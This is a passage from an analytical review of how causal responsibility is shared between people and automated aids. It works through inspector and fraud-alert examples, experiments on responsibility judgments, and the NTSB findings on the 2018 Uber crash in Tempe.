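In their 2023 model, Saad and Meyer call a drop of this kind a "Responsibility Cliff". They wanted a model for decisions whose conditions change along the way, violating the assumption of stationarity. They based it on causation strength instead of the entropy ratio. Measures of causation strength generally compare how likely an effect is with and without its supposed cause, so they can apply to a single moment in a changing process.

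Saad and Meyer applied the model to a person who sorts something into one of two categories while the situation develops. They found that automation needs high sensitivity to influence the person much, but even excellent automation is unlikely to move a person with high sensitivity away from their original position. Strong influence requires particular combinations of the two sensitivities, so a change in the person's ability, for example through fatigue, can sharply change both the automation's influence and the person's causal responsibility.

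The formulas used above show a similar pattern, although they measure responsibility differently.

| Inspector's sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a first impression that the good light contradicts | 35% | 65% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Share with the good light (sensitivity 2.3) | 51% | 42% | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| Share with a weak light (sensitivity 1) | 88% | 85% | 81% | 69% | 54% |

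With the good light, the share falls by nine points when the inspector's sensitivity drops from 3 to 2, and by another 30 when it drops from 2 to 1. With the weak light, the drop from 2 to 1 lowers the share by 17 points. Replacing the weak light with the good one therefore makes the inspector's contribution smaller and more dependent on whether the inspector is rested.

These figures assume that tired inspectors know how much worse they have become. If the inspector's sensitivity drops from 2 to 1 but the cutoffs stay the same, the share rises slightly, from 42% to 47%, while correct decisions fall from 91.8% to 85.3%. The inspector would have been right 87.8% of the time by relying more on the light. People who don't realize they are tired would therefore keep their influence over the outcome but make more mistakes than necessary.

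It therefore matters whether tired people can judge their own performance. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied detection and confidence in a task modelled on searching the ocean floor for threats. Naval operators who do this work must stay attentive through long missions and sometimes use a system that highlights possible targets. A responsibility model for such work would need to track both operators' ability and their beliefs about it.

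Changing conditions matter less if people settle on an answer early. In *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made a series of linked decisions with the help of a decision support system and mostly made up their minds in the first stage, so a drop in sensitivity during later stages would have little effect on their decisions. They also tended to take longer to decide when they used the system, so an analyst cannot assume that advice saves time.

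In *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024) developed a measure for ecological economics of how far an agent is causally responsible for the state of a system that changes over time. A simpler model is enough for an inspector's decisions on separate items, unless one decision affects the next, as it could if the inspector learns from the outcome.

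### Learning how good the light is

In the second calculation, the inspector always has one second to look and a sensitivity of 1, but at first thinks that the light is no better, with a sensitivity of 1 instead of 2.3. The inspector therefore believes that the light is right only 69% of the time, which makes L equal to 0.81. The cutoffs are −0.81 and +0.81 when they should be −1.95 and +1.95. The light's real accuracy is still 87.5%, so

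q = 0.875 × 0.096 + 0.125 × 0.379 = 0.131

and the share is 56%. Once the inspector learns how good the light is, the share falls to the 12% found earlier. Correct decisions rise from 83.9%, which is worse than copying the light, to 87.8%. The inspector contributes far less and the factory makes fewer mistakes.

The Beta model, the weighted count described earlier, can fill in the steps between the two. Suppose the initial belief counts as much as ten trials, successes and failures count equally, the inspector finds out each time whether the light was right, and the light's record is close to its average.

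| Outcomes seen | Believed accuracy of the light | Share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 56% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 78% | 33% | 86.9% |
| 50 | 84% | 18% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 86% | 15% | 87.8% |

The share falls by 23 points in the first ten items, so an average over the first hundred would describe neither new nor experienced inspectors. Accuracy levels off long before the share does, so a supervisor who watched only the error rate might conclude that nothing was changing after item 50.

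Experience may not lower the share all the way to its best value. If failures count twice as much as successes, belief settles at 78% and the share at 34%, almost three times the best value. The ratings for one aid in the picture-recognition experiment implied roughly this two-to-one weighting.

The calculation assumes that people act on how accurate they think the system is. The 2025 experiment on linked decisions supports this. Participants largely followed the rules for good decisions, but they applied them to the system's perceived accuracy, which sometimes differed from its real accuracy. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found a similar pattern in face matching. People who said they trusted a simulated face recognition system gained more from it than people who did not, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. In the example, the inspector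 overrules 38% of the light's mistakes before learning how good it is and only 7% afterwards.

In the face-matching experiment, however, even the people who trusted the system were less accurate on average than the system alone, whereas the fully informed inspector in the calculation does slightly better than the light. Real people seem to rely on the system too little even when their beliefs about it are correct, so a model that tracked only trust would predict too small a share of responsibility for experienced users. A responsibility model would probably also need the self-confidence and the threshold in Gao and Lee's model.

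### Haste that looks like involvement

For the third calculation, the inspector again has a sensitivity of 1 and knows how good the light is, but now answers at random on one item in five, because the belt is moving too fast to do anything else. Half of the random answers disagree with the light, so

q = 0.8 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.112

The share rises from 12% to 51%, while correct decisions fall from 87.8% to 80.2%. Only four of the 51 percentage points come from what the inspector saw (evidence), and the other 47 come from guessing (noise).

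Time pressure can therefore both lower the share, by weakening the inspector's evidence, and raise it, by making answers more erratic. These effects can cancel out. An inspector who has one second and guesses on 14% of items has the same share, 42%, as an inspector who has four seconds and never guesses, but the hurried inspector is right 82% of the time and the unhurried one 92%. An investigator who calculated only the share would conclude that speeding up the belt had made no difference to the inspector's part in the outcome.

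People who switch between sources of information can look as if they are sometimes guessing. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, suggest that people making quick decisions may do this, relying on the aid on some occasions and on their own evidence on others. They add that switching may help when the aid is imperfect. An inspector with one second who trusts only their own eyes on a fifth of items, and copies the light on the rest, would have a share of 37% and be right 84% of the time. This is worse than weighing both sources on every item, but it is not random. A model that allowed only for rational weighing and guessing would wrongly classify it as a mixture of the two.

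### What a full model would need

A time-dependent responsibility share must replace each constant in the calculation with a variable. Within a decision, the inspector's sensitivity d' becomes a function of viewing time. The square-root rule used here is the simplest choice, but a realistic function would have an upper limit. The function could also change over a shift or a career, through fatigue, practice or loss of skill.

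The believed accuracy of the light becomes a trust state that experience updates, as in the weighted count, with separate states for red and green if the two signals differ in quality. Finally, a noise term ρ gives the proportion of answers that depend on neither the item nor the light, and this proportion may grow as the deadline gets shorter. For the balanced example, the departures on item n after t seconds are then

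qₙ(t) = [1 − ρ(t)] × {r × Φ(−Lₙ/d'(t) − d'(t)/2) + (1 − r) × Φ(−Lₙ/d'(t) + d'(t)/2)} + ρ(t)/2

where Lₙ comes from what the inspector believes about the light by then, and r remains the light's real accuracy. The responsibility share follows from qₙ(t) as before, and an analyst can report the part due to noise separately. If the light's own quality changes, r needs an index as well.

The equation still leaves out who decides when to stop looking. An inspector who looks at each item until they are about 95% certain, counting the light as evidence, takes an average of 5.4 seconds without the light and 2.5 seconds with it. The inspector's share is 42%. If the belt instead gave every item 2.5 seconds, the share would be 33%, and correct decisions would fall from 95% to 90%. Inspectors who can choose when to stop spend about two seconds on items where the light is right and nearly six where it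 is wrong. Average decision time is therefore not enough to calculate the share, and the model needs a stopping rule, such as the bounds in evidence accumulation models.

*When not to help* (2025) shows how a step-by-step model might handle the decision whether to use advice. At each step, an AI can offer or withhold advice, and the person either follows it or decides alone, with a chance of success that depends on how hard the task is. But the model assumes that the advice is never wrong. In a responsibility model, a person's contribution is valuable mostly when the advice is wrong, so this assumption would remove most of that value.

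### Whether enough data could exist

We cannot identify the causes of the share from the share alone. We can learn more from how often the inspector overrules the light when it is right, and how often when it is wrong.

| Inspector | Share | Correct | Overrules the light when it is right | Overrules the light when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second to look | 12% | 88% | 1% | 7% |
| Four seconds to look | 42% | 92% | 2% | 51% |
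| One second, guesses on 14% of items | 42% | 82% | 8% | 14% |
| One second, guesses on 20% of items | 51% | 80% | 11% | 16% |
| One second, thinks the light is weak | 56% | 84% | 10% | 38% |
| Tired, with cutoffs that no longer fit | 47% | 85% | 7% | 32% |

Guessing raises the inspector's rate of catching mistakes and rate of discarding correct advice by about the same amount, while a longer look mainly raises the first. An inspector who thinks the light is weak catches many mistakes but also discards a good deal of correct advice.

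The figures for the tired inspector are harder to interpret because they would be exactly the same for a rested inspector with a sensitivity of 1 who knew how good the light was but shifted the cutoffs only half as far as they should. Douer and Meyer's students did roughly this with the even light. Researchers could not tell the two inspectors apart from aided decisions alone, however many they collected. They would also need a rested baseline for the same person, or ratings of how well people think they can see.

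They would also need to know what people would have answered without the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on having the person's own prediction from before they see the AI's recommendation, so that results can be compared with the best combination of the two. Asking for that prediction every time would take up some of the decision time under study, so mixing trials with and without the light would be safer here.

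The light's mistakes are the scarcest data. A researcher needs about 90 of them to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often the inspector catches them. A light that is right 87.5% of the time makes that many in about 720 items. Douer and Meyer's students made 50 scored decisions with each light, and a light this accurate would make about six mistakes in that many decisions. In the air traffic experiment, each person made 1,200 decisions with an aid that was wrong 10% of the time. That gives about 120 mistakes per person, enough for one usable estimate each.

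Longer laboratory sessions are possible. In one experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, 36 students took part for three hours each. At five seconds per decision, a session of that length would allow about 2,000 decisions, enough for nearly three estimates per person. A researcher could use these to compare viewing times of one, two and four seconds, provided nothing else changed during the session.

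But trust changes much faster than this. In the calculation above, the inspector learns most within the first 50 items, while a single estimate takes 720. Making the light less accurate would produce more mistakes to study, but it would also lower the trust the researcher is trying to measure.

Shorter windows introduce other errors. In a window of 50 items, an inspector may never depart from the light, which would give a share of zero. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses a standard correction for similar cases in signal detection, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of relevant trials. With 25 red and 25 green signals, applying this correction to departures from the light would turn zero departures into a rate of 2% and a share of 14%. This avoids an implausible zero, but the 14% comes from the correction rather than the inspector's behavior.

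Researchers could avoid short windows by pooling decisions from many people. A hundred inspectors make 1,000 decisions in their first ten items, which is enough to estimate an average share for that stage. Researchers could then fit one learning curve to everyone while letting individuals vary around it. The 2026 guide by Strickland and colleagues includes code for fitting evidence accumulation models of automated advice, but researchers would have to add the trust state. The average curve would be a poor guide to someone whose trust swings widely or never forms, and an investigation after an accident usually concerns one person.

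Workplaces such as factories and software companies, by contrast, can log thousands of decisions a day but often don't know which were right or what the person saw. Douer and Meyer advise limiting the calculation to periods when the probabilities are stable and, where that is impossible, testing how much the result depends on the inputs. They add that exact values may be unnecessary because the ratio between the system's sensitivity and the person's can narrow the share of responsibility to a limited range.

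That advice works less well once time and trust can vary. Suppose a firm knows only that its inspectors spend one to four seconds looking at each item, believe that the light is right between 69% and 87.5% of the time, and guess on no more than a fifth of items. The share could be anywhere from 12% to 78%. If the firm learns from its logs that the inspectors always have four seconds, the range narrows to between 42% and 78%. If it learns that they always have one second, the range is still 12% to 73%, because they might be sensibly following the light, which gives a low share, or distrusting it, guessing, or both, which can give a high one.

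## Judging a single past event in the light of time and experience

An investigator who wants to know why one defective item reached a customer will learn little from an inspector's average share of responsibility. An inspector whose share was 12% over a year may have accepted a green light on this item without looking, or may have overruled a red one after a careful look. The investigator can't calculate a share for the one item either, because the calculation uses entropy, which measures how much decisions vary, and there is only one decision.

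In 2023, Douer and Meyer proposed two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's choice was. Both apply only when the person chose the action. If the system acted alone, as when a car brakes before its driver reacts, they set the person's contribution at zero.

### Who supplied the information

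Douer and Meyer begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that UBS had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. But fraud detection systems raise many false alarms, so ignoring a warning can be sensible even if it later turns out to be right.

Their numerical example has no particular setting, but it could describe a bank employee who checks transactions for fraud. One transaction in five is fraudulent. An automated system with a sensitivity of 2 flags 69% of the fraudulent transactions and 7% of the honest ones. The employee's own sensitivity is 1.5. A correct decision earns 10 points, treating an honest transaction as fraud costs 10, and missing a fraud costs 20. (The paper's list of payoffs gives the last figure as 20, without the minus sign, but its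 calculations use −20.)

The system flags a transaction. The employee examines it, finds strong signs that it is legitimate, and dismisses the alert. The transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

To find out where the information came from, Douer and Meyer compare what a rational person would believe in three situations.

| Information used | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|
| The alert alone | 72% |
| The employee's own observation alone | 1% |
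| Both | 8% |

The human share of the information is

share = D(both, alert alone) / [D(both, alert alone) + D(both, observation alone)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For two sets P and Q with the average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)]

In the example, the combined belief is 0.58 away from the belief based on the alert and 0.16 away from the one based on the observation. The human share is therefore 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) = 79%. The employee supplied most of the information for this decision, even though the system is generally better at detecting fraud.

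A ratio does not show how far apart the beliefs were. If the alert and the observation point to almost the same probability, tiny differences determine the share, so Douer and Meyer advise reporting the two distances as well. The calculation also assumes that the employee combined the evidence rationally. It would give the same 79% for an employee who saw the same signs but dismissed the alert out of irritation.

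### Whether the choice was reasonable

The other measure compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action)

With an 8% chance of fraud, dismissing the alert is worth 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points on average. Treating the transaction as fraud is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4 points. Dismissing the alert was the best choice and scores 100%, while the alternative scores almost zero. The employee's decision was fully reasonable, even though it would end badly 8% of the time.

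The best action always scores 100%, but the score of any other action depends on the units. If an analyst divides all the payoffs in the example by 100, as when converting cents to dollars, the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 0.16. Treating the transaction as fraud now scores 85%, although the decision is the same. Most actions in Douer and Meyer's calculations score close to 0 or 100%. They attribute this to the exponential formula, but the size of the payoffs they chose matters just as much.

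An analyst could set the scale by estimating, from earlier decisions, how large a difference in value people need before they reliably choose the better option. Without a step like this, the score shows which action was best but not how bad the others were.

### What the person could have seen and known

Neither measure includes time, but both depend on what the person had time to observe and what they had learned about the system from experience.

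If the employee has only a third as long to look, and evidence builds up evenly, as in the accumulation models described earlier, the signs of honesty are a third as strong on the logarithmic scale. With these payoffs, dismissing the alert is better only if the chance of fraud is below 40%.

| Time to look | Share of alerts that are right, in the employee's experience | Chance of fraud | Better choice |
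|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72% | 8% | Dismiss the alert |
| One third | 72% | 45% | Treat as fraud |
| One third | 50% | 25% | Dismiss the alert |

When 72% of alerts are right and the employee has the full time to decide, the employee is right to dismiss the alert. If the same employee has only a third of that time, they should follow it, and the human share of the information falls from 79% to 38%. Even then, dismissing the alert is reasonable if experience has given the employee good reason to think that only half of all alerts are right.

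The investigator therefore needs to find out how accurate the employee had reason to think the system was, based on their experience with earlier alerts. This may differ from both the system's actual accuracy and what the employee believed. An employee who has seen whether hundreds of alerts were right has little excuse for badly misjudging their accuracy. If the bank never told its employees which alerts were right, it is partly responsible for their mistaken beliefs.

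The investigator also needs to know what the employee could have seen in the time available. Someone who follows an alert without looking at the transaction has a human share of zero and a reasonableness score of 100%, since following the alert is the best choice for anyone who knows nothing else. Both values are the same whether the deadline left no time to look or the employee spent that time reading the news. To distinguish these cases, the investigator would have to repeat the calculation with the evidence an attentive person would have gathered before the deadline.

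### How people assign responsibility

People judging an accident may consider what would have happened otherwise, what the person knew, or who was in control. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested these possibilities in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. Their 50 participants watched 16 simulated car journeys. In each journey, a human and an AI worked together but failed to reach the human's workplace on time. The human knew about road closures and the AI knew about traffic jams, but neither knew about accidents. At some point the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. Participants rated the responsibility of the human and the AI from 0 to 100.

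In each of the eight pairs of journeys, the car took the same route, but the human's other option would have succeeded in one journey and failed in the other. Participants held the human 6.5 points more responsible when the other option would have succeeded, but the 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.8, so there may be no effect. Participants also held the human more responsible when the choice was wrong given what the human knew at the time. The AI's average responsibility rating was lower than the human's, and the human's choice made no difference to it.

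A model that combined what would have happened if the human had chosen differently with how likely that choice was had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the human's responsibility. But for 21 of the 50 participants, the best predictor was how long the human had been in control. The AI's time in control also had a correlation of 0.96 with the average ratings of its responsibility. Many people may therefore judge responsibility partly by time in control, even if the decision that caused the delay took only a moment.

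In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much choice people had. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI blocked options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those in the other three groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly. Since none of the six actions could have prevented the last crash, having a choice seems to have mattered more than being able to prevent it.

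Another possible explanation is that participants with one option felt less responsible partly because they had crashed the drone less often. The AI always left the correct action available in the first nine situations, so these participants made fewer mistakes.

A deadline could have a similar effect if it is too short for people to compare their options, but everyone in the drone experiment had the same seven seconds. In the military experiment described earlier, a much shorter deadline made people feel only slightly less responsible.

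People may make little allowance for a lack of time when they judge others. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers cannot reasonably avoid. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held supervisors more responsible for the wrongful action of a supervised AI or robot than for that of a fully autonomous one.

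Someone with a formal duty to supervise can therefore be blamed for harm they had little chance to prevent. Douer and Meyer use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who bear the moral and legal responsibility for a system's faults. They hope their measures will help identify such cases.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car developed by Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline.

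| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, bringing the pedestrian into an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
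| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The software had repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

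The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The estimate depends on how well people could see that night. In the car's video recordings, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police test, an officer in the same car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and looking for a pedestrian, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed the pedestrian from a shorter distance.

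The operator had little time to react, but probably enough, and she was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

Applied literally, Douer and Meyer's measures would assign her little or no responsibility. The car controlled its own movement until the last instant, so her contribution would be zero. Even if an investigator treats her failure to intervene as a choice, she had seen almost nothing of the road in the previous five seconds, so she supplied almost none of the information. Doing nothing was also reasonable for someone who had seen no sign of danger. But an attentive operator would have seen the pedestrian, and that evidence would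 have far outweighed the absence of an alert.

We should therefore judge the operator's earlier decision to watch the phone, and that judgment depends on what her experience entitled her to believe about the car. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if none of those trips had involved an emergency, the true rate could still be as high as 4% of trips, at the usual 95% confidence level. That risk is far too high to justify looking away for long when a mistake can kill someone. Uber's training also covered jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

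Experience may have misled her about warnings, however. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that its driving system was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later. Someone used to such alerts might expect one in an emergency too. But in the emergency, the software waited a second without alerting her, which left her only a fifth of a second to react.

### The company's part

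Uber's decisions had reduced the time available. The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even without a response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

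The warning alone might have come too late for a distracted operator, since this one had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert. Automatic braking would not have depended on her response. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research also tested the same model of car with a dummy on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

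Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person monitored the road and the other recorded unusual events. A simpler tablet display then allowed one person to do both jobs, so Uber could put more cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The lone operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to phone use.

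Uber had reason to know that operators used their phones. Cameras filmed them as they worked, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

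The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, so these findings do not establish how blame should be shared.

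Douer and Meyer's measures would not fully divide responsibility either, because they compare one person with one system. In Tempe, "the system" includes decisions by people at Uber about when the car should brake, when it should sound an alert and how many people should be on board. An investigator who assigned 20% to the operator would still have to decide how much of the other 80% belonged to her managers and the engineers.

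### Fixing the time in advance

Investigators in Tempe had to reconstruct how much time the operator had. A rule can instead set a takeover period in advance by requiring an automated car to warn its driver a certain number of seconds before handing over control. This makes responsibility easier to divide, because the car must keep driving safely until the period ends.

Uber's software gave the operator an early alert in some situations, such as when the car was about to leave the mapped area. If the operator did not take over, the software sounded another alert and gradually slowed the car. After a sudden fault, the alert came only when the driving system disengaged.

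A car can warn its driver only of events it can predict. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have given two seconds' warning, whatever the rules required. For such events, either the car must be able to respond safely by itself or someone must already be watching the road.

A fixed period is also the same for every driver. Three seconds may be enough for someone who is watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's procedures required, but not for someone who has to look up from a film and work out what is happening. If a rule allows drivers to look away, the period has to be long enough for them to understand the situation as well as to move their hands and feet. Months of uneventful driving could make drivers slower to do this, so a period that is long enough for new drivers may be too short for experienced ones.

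Arizona's traffic laws contain both kinds of standard. Drivers must "exercise due care" to avoid hitting pedestrians. To judge whether a driver did, a court must ask what a careful driver would have seen and done in the time available. The law also bans watching video while driving, and a court can apply that ban without estimating how much time the driver had. The ban is easier to enforce, but it doesn't cover a driver who faces the road without paying attention.

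When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added safeguards that applied before an emergency arose. The cars again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours per shift in that seat, with a compulsory break after two. Uber also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking.
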